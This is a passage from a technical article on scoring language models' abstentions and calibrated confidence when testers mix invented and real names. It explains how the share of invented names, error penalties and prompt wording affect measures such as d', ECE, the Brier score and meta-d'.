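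| Model | Not attempted | Correct | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.6% | 23.5% | 36.9% | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
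| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| o1-mini | 28.5% | 8.1% | 63.4% | −55.3 | −118.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9% | 8.6% | 90.5% | −81.9 | −172.4 |

GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth when errors carry a penalty of 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. The two models that abstained most rank first and second when the penalty is 2. A model that always abstains would score higher than all eight models at either penalty.

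A penalty of 1 corresponds to a target of 50%, and a model scores above zero only if more than half of its attempted answers are correct. The best of the eight, o1-preview, got 47% of its attempted answers right. Any model could have scored zero by abstaining on every question, so the negative scores mean that all eight models' thresholds for answering were too low for these penalties. However, the instructions did not mention a penalty, and the same models might have abstained more selectively if told about one. Ravikumar notes that re-scoring fixed replies does not show how a model would behave at other thresholds.

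The re-scored ranking also mixes knowledge with caution. Claude 3 Sonnet comes first with a penalty of 2, although it answered fewer than 6% of the questions correctly. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores across the whole range of targets, with the abstention rate beside them. One range is enough because only one number matters for any set of rewards. This is the confidence above which answering pays, according to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970:

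target = (reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer)

The models in the table are now old, but most newer ones also score poorly when errors are penalized. Ravikumar reports that only three of 36 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 index that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

### When the prompt states the share

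A model can adjust its threshold to the share of invented names only if it has some information about that share, and the simplest way to provide this is to state the share. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this in a different task, in which models judged whether a German text was by a human or an AI. The signal is an AI text and the positive response is "AI", so a lower c means that a model answers "AI" more readily. The study tested six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant).

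One sentence in the prompt stated that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI, while the texts stayed the same. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. The criterion didn't change in the other 24, where the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19.

Sensitivity (d′) changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough under every condition, the criterion changed reliably in all of them and d′ in only 3. Stating the share of invented names therefore mainly shifted the criterion, as signal detection theory predicts.

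Laubrock also asked whether the shift was the right size. Shares of 80% and 20% correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 16. An ideal observer would therefore move the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77. For a model as sensitive as A and B, that is a change in c of 1.53.

| | Shift in log-odds from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 |
| Six models before post-training | 0.18 to 1.40 |
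| Five of them after post-training | 3.67 to 10.93 |
| The sixth (OLMo 3 Think) after post-training | 1.21 |

Before post-training, all six models gave the stated share too little weight. Afterwards, five of them gave it too much, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average, about two-thirds of the effect of changing the stated share from 20% to 80%.

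These models were also poor judges of the texts, with d′ often near or below zero. An observer with almost no useful evidence should give whichever answer the stated share favours. The results show that models act on a stated share, but they are weaker evidence that a model would weigh that share sensibly against good evidence of its own. Laubrock's models also had to choose between two labels, so the results don't show whether a model would abstain more often after reading that most of the names are invented.

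### When the prompt states the risk

A prompt can also state the cost of an error. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. One version of the prompt described one answer as high-risk, another described the other answer as high-risk, and a third did not mention risk. Each condition used at least 10,000 sentences, so sampling error was very small.

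If a model takes the risk into account, it should demand more evidence before giving the risky answer, and its criterion should move accordingly. The table shows how far c moved between the two risk prompts:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Deleted "the" | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

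All nine shifts were in the cautious direction. Servajean and Servajean conclude that language models have a general ability to adjust their criterion to the context. The consistent direction supports this, but the sizes of the shifts differ greatly. GPT-5's smallest shift is more than twice the largest shift in either of the other models. GPT-5 ran in reasoning mode and DeepSeek did not, which may account for some of the gap.

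The prompts gave no figures for the risk, so no particular shift was correct. The formula for the best threshold can still convert each shift into an implied ratio of severity between the two errors, using the values of d′ that Servajean and Servajean measured for the same tasks in separate runs. In the first two tasks, GPT-5 behaved roughly as if the risky error were 12 or 13 times as bad as the other. The implied ratios for DeepSeek and Mistral, over all three tasks, were between 1.3 and 2.5. If a user wrote "high risk" and meant that one error was a hundred times as bad as the other, all three models would have adjusted too little on those tasks.

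Stating a risk sometimes changed sensitivity (d′). In the task with the deleted word, GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the prompt without risk and one of the risk prompts. In the speech task, a similar comparison showed a difference of 18%. Most other differences in d′ were not statistically significant. A tester who adds a warning about fabrication to a prompt should therefore recalculate both d′ and c.

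### Names asked alone and names asked in batches

If a tester asks about each name in a new conversation and does not mention the share of invented names, the model has no information about the rest of the list. Its replies therefore cannot depend on whether 10% or 90% of the names are invented, and H, F, d′ and c are independent of p. The model also cannot adapt its threshold to the share, so low accuracy at an unusual share is not evidence that the model is bad at adapting.

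Training and the prompt still give the model a threshold. If a developer trained it on equal numbers of invented and real names, with equal penalties, the threshold might end up near the midpoint. A model with a d′ of 1.81 would then refuse 18% of real names, which would be a poor policy for users who rarely ask about invented ones. The wording of a single question, such as "Does it exist?", can also act as a hint about the share of invented names.

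When a prompt contains a batch of names, however, the model's answer about one name could depend on the others. If 15 of 20 names are obviously invented, the model could infer that the rest are probably invented too, and abstain more readily on all 20. The same could happen in a long conversation where the earlier questions remain in the model's context, especially if the tester says which replies were right. The hit and false-alarm rates would then change with p, and two testers using different shares of invented names could get different values of c for the same model and names.

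Servajean and Servajean sent every sentence in a new conversation, and mention sending sentences in batches only as a variation that might affect the responses. Laubrock's results make an effect of batching plausible, but a model may be able to use a share stated in a sentence and still be unable to infer one from a list.

A tester can check whether a model adjusts to the share of invented names by asking about the same 100 invented and 100 real names in three kinds of batch. Extra names bring the share of invented names in each batch to 10%, 50% or 90%, but the tester scores only the replies about the original 200. If the model infers the share and uses it ideally, c should fall by ln 81 divided by d′ between the 10% and the 90% batches, or 2.43 for a d′ of 1.81. If the model ignores the share, c should stay the same. Replies within a batch can influence each other, so the bootstrap for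 the confidence intervals should resample whole batches instead of single names.

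## How the share of invented names affects measured calibration

Besides recording whether a model abstains, a tester can ask it how likely a name is to be real, from 0% to 100%. The model is calibrated if its estimates match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the names it rates 90% likely to be real are real. Those frequencies depend on the share of invented names (p), so a model that is calibrated on the names its users ask about can look badly overconfident in a test with a larger share of invented names.

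### Two meanings of calibration

Some papers use "calibration" loosely, to mean that a model abstains when it should or has a sensible idea of what it knows. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the heading "Knowledge calibration" for models' ratings of how much they know about real bacteria. These ratings are words such as "limited" and "extensive", so they can't be compared with observed frequencies.

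The loose meaning of "calibrated" is especially misleading for a test made only of invented names, such as the one with bacterial names, because a model that always abstains would get a perfect score and count as perfectly calibrated. GPT-5 nano ranked first on the bacterial test by abstaining on 99.5% of the invented names, but it also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models.

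### Calibration error and the Brier score

In the strict sense, calibration needs a statement that is either true or false, such as "this name is real". The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the names into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps between confidence and frequency, weighting each bin by the number of names in it:

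ECE = Σ (names in bin / all names) × |share of real names in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model assigns every name a 99% probability of being real, all the names fall into one bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 when 1% of the names are invented and 0.49 when half are. The model's sensitivity is zero in both cases because it gives real and invented names the same probability. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call the first case a climatological forecast, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions. A weather forecaster could produce one by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning.

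*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes a real case close to this one. Temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced the language model Jais's calibration error to a small value. But 98% of the Arabic questions then fell into two confidence bins centred near 27% to 35%, close to the score from guessing. The area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones was at most 0.60, not far above chance.

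The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence that a name is real and the outcome, which is 1 for a real name and 0 for an invented one. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 99% gives a squared difference of 0.0001 if the name is real and 0.98 if it is invented. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score when its stated confidence matches its own probability estimate. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a model with good evidence about each name could still bring its ECE to 0 by ignoring that evidence and always stating the overall share of real names.

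The Brier score also depends on p. A model with no evidence does best by stating the share of real names each time, which gives a score of p(1 − p). This score is 0.0099 when 1% of the names are invented, 0.09 when 10% are, and 0.25 when half are. A score of 0.10 is therefore slightly worse than a model could get with no evidence in the 10% test, but good in the half-and-half test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) makes its scores easier to judge by comparing them with a baseline of 0.1875, the score of a guesser who says 25% and is right a quarter of the time. Five of its 15 models did worse.

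If every name in the test is invented, a model that assigns a probability of 0% each time has a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Every other model looks overconfident, even if its probabilities would be well calibrated on the names its users ask about.

### A calibrated model that looks overconfident

Suppose a model is calibrated when 1% of the names users ask about are invented. Out of 10,000 names, 9,900 are then real and 100 are invented. If the model rates 100 of the 10,000 names as 95% likely to be real, 95 of those 100 are real and 5 are invented. It therefore gives this rating to about 1% of the real names (95 of 9,900) and 5% of the invented ones (5 of 100).

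A tester then asks about 5,000 names of each kind. At the same rates, the model gives the 95% rating to 48 real names and 250 invented ones, so only 16% of the names with this rating are real. With 9,000 real and 1,000 invented names, it gives the rating to 86 real names and 50 invented ones, so 63% are real.

The same result follows from the odds. A confidence of q means odds of q/(1 − q) that the name is real. As in the derivation of the best threshold, they are the odds before seeing the name, here (1 − p)/p, multiplied by a likelihood ratio that depends only on the evidence. If the share changes from p₁ to p₂, only the odds before seeing the name change:

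**odds at p₂ = odds at p₁ × [(1 − p₂)/p₂] / [(1 − p₁)/p₁]**

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Raising the share of invented names from 1% to 50% divides the odds by 99, which gives 0.19 to 1, or 16%. Raising it from 1% to 10% divides them by 11, which gives 1.73 to 1, or 63%.

The next table applies this to all the names in a test, for a model with a d′ of 1.81 (the same as models A and B), normal distributions of equal spread and perfect calibration at p = 1%. The second and third columns show how often the model gives each rating to each kind of name. The last three show what proportion of the names with that rating are real.

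| Stated confidence that the name is real | Real names with this rating | Invented names with this rating | Proportion real, p = 1% | Proportion real, p = 10% | Proportion real, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 81.7% | 18.3% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 95% to 99% | 14.8% | 32.0% | 98% | 81% | 32% |
| 90% to 95% | 2.2% | 16.0% | 93% | 55% | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 81% | 28% | 4% |
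| Below 50% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |

In the half-and-half test, the model is far too confident at every level. Its summary scores look almost as bad as those of the model that says 99% for every name:

| | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model that always says 99% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| ECE, model with a d′ of 1.81 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Brier score, model that always says 99% | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 0.49 |
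| Brier score, model with a d′ of 1.81 | 0.0088 | 0.081 | 0.40 |
| Brier score, d′ of 1.81, odds rescaled to p | 0.0088 | 0.059 | 0.13 |

ECE is nearly the same for the two models at each of the three shares, although one cannot recognise invented names and the other is quite good at it. The last row shows that the informed model's original odds already contained evidence about which names were invented. After those odds are rescaled to the share in the test, the model's Brier score at p = 50% falls from 0.40 to 0.13, and its ECE is 0 at every share.

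A tester who records only the model's confidence in its favoured answer can miss this pattern. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) calls a match between this confidence and accuracy top-label calibration, the weakest form of calibration. In the half-and-half test, 16% of the names that the model rates 95% likely to be real are real, while 99.95% of those it rates 95% likely to be invented are invented. Putting both groups in one "95% sure" bin mixes severe overconfidence with slight underconfidence.

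### Overconfidence that comes from the tester

In this example, the model appears overconfident only because of the share of invented names the tester chose. In other cases the model itself is the cause, and the odds formula helps to tell these cases apart. Changing the share multiplies the odds at every level of confidence by the same number, so the ratio between the odds at any two levels stays the same.

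Suppose a model uses only two ratings, 90% and 10%. Its stated odds that a name is real are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 81. In a test where half the names are invented, 60% of the names it rates 90% and 40% of the names it rates 10% are real, so the actual odds differ by a factor of only 2.25. No share of invented names would make this model calibrated, because its ratings are much further apart than its evidence supports.

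On a graph of actual against stated log-odds, a different share of invented names moves the whole line up or down, while ratings that are too extreme give it a slope below 1. Temperature scaling changes only the slope, so it cannot correct for a new share. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) confirmed this for medical images, where calibration error generally grew as the shares of the classes moved away from those in development. Temperature scaling alone did not correct the error, but a method that also shifted the scores and took account of the new shares did correct it.

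A tester can also calculate which share a model's ratings would suit. At that share, the average confidence has to equal the proportion of real names, which gives:

p/(1 − p) = (1 − average confidence for real names) / average confidence for invented names

The model in the example has an average confidence of 99.1% for real names and 88.0% for invented ones. These figures give odds of about 1/99, so the implied share of invented names, p, is 1%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses a similar idea, the implicit prior, for the shares consistent with a model's own probabilities. Language models do not come with a stated share, so an estimate like this is a useful starting point, but it does not prove that the model is calibrated at that share. For example, the model with two ratings has an implied share of 50% but is not calibrated at any share.

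In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. In one set, HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied by the testers, about half of them deliberately false. "Accuracy" on this set is the proportion of supplied answers that are true, 52.12%, regardless of how the models rate them.

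Michael and colleagues report that the models were overconfident on HaluEval. But a model calibrated on a set where 80% of the answers are true would also look overconfident on HaluEval, because only 84% of the answers it rated at 95% would be true. The share of true answers the testers chose may therefore account for part of the result. The paper measures overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy, which can't show how large that part is, but average confidence calculated separately for true and false answers would.

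The LifeEval questions are better evidence against the models. A model guesses a person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, one year either side, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years either side, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. The models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence because each question includes the range, whereas a question about a single name doesn't show what share of the other names are invented.

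*MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, falls between these cases. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. ECE ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2, which the paper calls reasonable, to 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. ECE would be lower on a set with more easy questions, so these values do not describe everyday use. However, the questions show which culture they are about, and a model could have learned to be less confident about unfamiliar cultures.

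### Correcting for the share

The simplest remedy is to report the ratings separately for real and invented names, as in the second and third columns of the table of ratings. These separate ratings, like the hit and false-alarm rates, do not depend on p, so readers can combine them for whatever share of invented names they expect.

A tester who wants a single score can reweight the test to a stated share of invented names. To turn a half-and-half test into one with 1% invented names, the tester counts each invented name as 0.02 of a name and each real one as 1.98. The model's ratings stay the same, so the result shows whether they are calibrated for users who ask about invented names 1% of the time. In the example, the ECE falls from 0.44 to 0. Reweighting requires a long list of names. With 200 of each kind, the 95% rating in the example would go to about two real names and ten invented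 ones, too few for a reliable estimate.

Rescaling the odds changes the model's numbers instead of the weights. If users expect half the names to be invented, they should read the model's 95% as 16%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even an ideal classifier needs this correction when the shares change. If a model's ratings are wrong at every share, the tester must first correct them using a sample of labelled names and then apply the odds formula. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that combining these two steps gives the best correction.

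When nobody knows the share in advance, a tester can report results over a range. Flores and colleagues ask experts for a lower and an upper limit, then average a model's performance over shares spaced evenly in log-odds between them, so that one in 1,000 is about halfway between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Their score measures the benefit of the resulting decisions, but the range is just as useful for ECE. The example model is slightly underconfident when 0.1% of the names are invented (an ECE of 0.008), calibrated at 1%, and overconfident at 10% (an ECE of 0.08).

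When few names are invented, confidence also needs a finer scale. The odds at 99.9% are ten times the odds at 99%, but ten equal bins put both in the top bin, along with 98.7% of the example model's real names and 66% of its invented ones. Errors within that bin can cancel out. Rounding makes the problem worse, and on LifeEval, 91.4% of the ratings from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%. A model that rounds this way can give 95% or 100% but nothing in between, where most names belong if only 1% are invented. The tester could instead ask the model how many out of 1,000 similar names would be invented.

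### When the names themselves differ

Reweighting and rescaling both assume that the test differs from real use only in its share of invented names. The real names in the test must resemble the real names that users ask about, and the same goes for the invented names. Statisticians call this assumption label shift. It often fails for invented names, because testers try to make them hard to recognise as invented.

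Suppose users' invented names are fairly easy to tell from real ones, with a d′ of 1.81, while the tester's look more familiar to the model and reduce d′ to 1. In a test with equal numbers of real and invented names, 91% of the names that the example model rates 99.9% likely to be real would be real if the test used the easier invented names. With the harder ones, only 71% are. If the tester rescales that 71% to match a 1% share of invented names, it becomes 99.6%. The tester would then estimate that about one in 240 of these names is invented, although the true figure for the model's users is one in 1,000.

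The kind of invented name can matter a lot. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether invented things existed, and it failed to abstain on 2.8% of the technical terms and 29.3% of the entities. A "yes" from this model is therefore much weaker evidence that an entity exists than that a term does, unless its replies about real entities and real terms differ just as much. A correction based on one kind of name would not suit the other. The mix of common and rare real names can cause the same problem.

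The area under the ROC curve stays the same if only the share of invented names changes. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that a different area therefore rules out label shift. In the example with harder names, the area falls from 0.90 to 0.76. An unchanged area doesn't prove that the names are alike, and comparing areas requires a labelled sample of users' real questions.

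### Should a model cope with any share?

Users rarely tell a model what share of their names are invented, and the share varies between users. Arguably, a good model should be robust to this variation, and a test in which half the names are invented is a fair way to check. Some users do face that share, for instance when checking a list of references they already suspect, and the test's result is right for them.

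The odds formula changes every confidence except 0% and 100%, so a model that is ever unsure can be calibrated at only one share of invented names. If the model isn't told the share, a test mostly measures how close that share is to the one at which the model is calibrated. To test robustness fairly, the tester would state the share in the prompt and check whether the model's confidence changes by the right amount. If the stated share rises from 1% to 50%, a 95% confidence that a name is real should drop to 16%. Laubrock's models, which judged whether texts were written by humans or AI, adjusted to a stated share, but usually by too much or too little.

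A system that handles many names at once can also estimate the share without labels. It starts with a guess, rescales all its ratings to that share, takes their average as a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Typed Decision Models* tested this procedure in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimates got worse as calibration did, especially when the model was underconfident, but they were still far closer to the true shares than with no correction. The procedure can't correct ratings of exactly 0% or 100%, since rescaling leaves them unchanged. It also doesn't help a model that sees only one name in a new conversation.

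### Confidence in the model's own judgement

A model's confidence can also be about its decision rather than the name. Psychologists call the original decision, such as whether a name is real or invented, the type-1 task. The type-2 task is to judge whether that decision was right. The type-2 hit rate is the proportion of right decisions that the model labels as sure, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the proportion of wrong decisions that it labels as sure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) calculates a type-2 d′ from these two rates.

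Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 real names and 80 of 100 invented names correctly, so both have an ordinary d′ of 1.68. The first reports high confidence in 120 of its 160 correct decisions and 30 of its 40 wrong ones. Both rates are 75%, so its type-2 d′ is 0 and its confidence doesn't help a user tell correct decisions from wrong ones. The second reports high confidence in 120 correct decisions but only 10 wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d′ of 1.35.

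Type-2 scores are hard to compare between models with different type-1 ability, because better evidence usually makes it easier for a model to detect its own mistakes. Meta-d′ is meant to account for this, and is defined as the type-1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as expected from the model's decisions, and a lower value means they lose information. *Rescaling confidence* (Dai, 2026) used meta-d′ to study how the choice of rating scale affects language models' stated confidence.

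Meta-d′ requires a type-1 task with two alternatives, such as labeling each name "real" or "invented". An open question such as "When did the fair begin?" does not meet this condition. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applied meta-d′ to open questions in March 2026 and later replaced it with a different measure. The third version, dated 30 July, keeps the new measure and corrects the scoring of the answers. The study combines the 168,000 answers from Cacioli's temperature study with 56,000 answers to the same questions from a fourth model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, for a total of 224,000.

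The models always gave an answer, and the questions included no second class, such as invented names. The original analysis used right and wrong answers as the two classes. That made d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of correctness and confidence, so the M-ratio was bound to be close to 1.

The replacement measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, as a fraction of that uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence reveals nothing. As in the temperature study, confidence here means average log-probability, not a number that the model states. With the corrected scoring, the results for 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1 were:

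| Model | Correct answers | Information in confidence | Area under the type-2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The difference affects how much accuracy a system gains by discarding uncertain answers. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for the base Llama model and by 17 for Gemma.

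The table is weak evidence that more accurate models have less informative confidence. The rank correlation is −0.80 across only four models, and it was zero on the other 3,000 questions. The second version of the study reported a perfect inverse relation, but this disappeared when Cacioli corrected the automatic scorer, which had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Mistral then fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. In a hand check, 18.4% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejected were right, so the order could change again.

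Unlike the area under the ROC curve, the information measure also depends on how common each class is, even though it is a fraction of the total uncertainty. For example, Model A's abstentions provide 0.30 of the information about which names are invented when half the names are invented, but only 0.14 when 1% are.

All of Cacioli's questions were about real things, so the study can't show whether the models recognise invented ones. A model could be unsure of the dates it gets wrong and still confidently describe an invented fair, or it could reject every invented fair but be as sure of its wrong dates as of its right ones.

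If such a test included invented names, its type-2 score would mix the two abilities in proportions that depend on p. Suppose a model answers every question and is wrong about 20% of the real names. If 10% of the names are invented, they account for 36% of its wrong answers, so the score mainly reflects whether the model's confidence drops when it is wrong about real things. If 50% are invented, they account for 83% of its wrong answers, and the score mainly reflects whether its confidence drops for things that do not exist.
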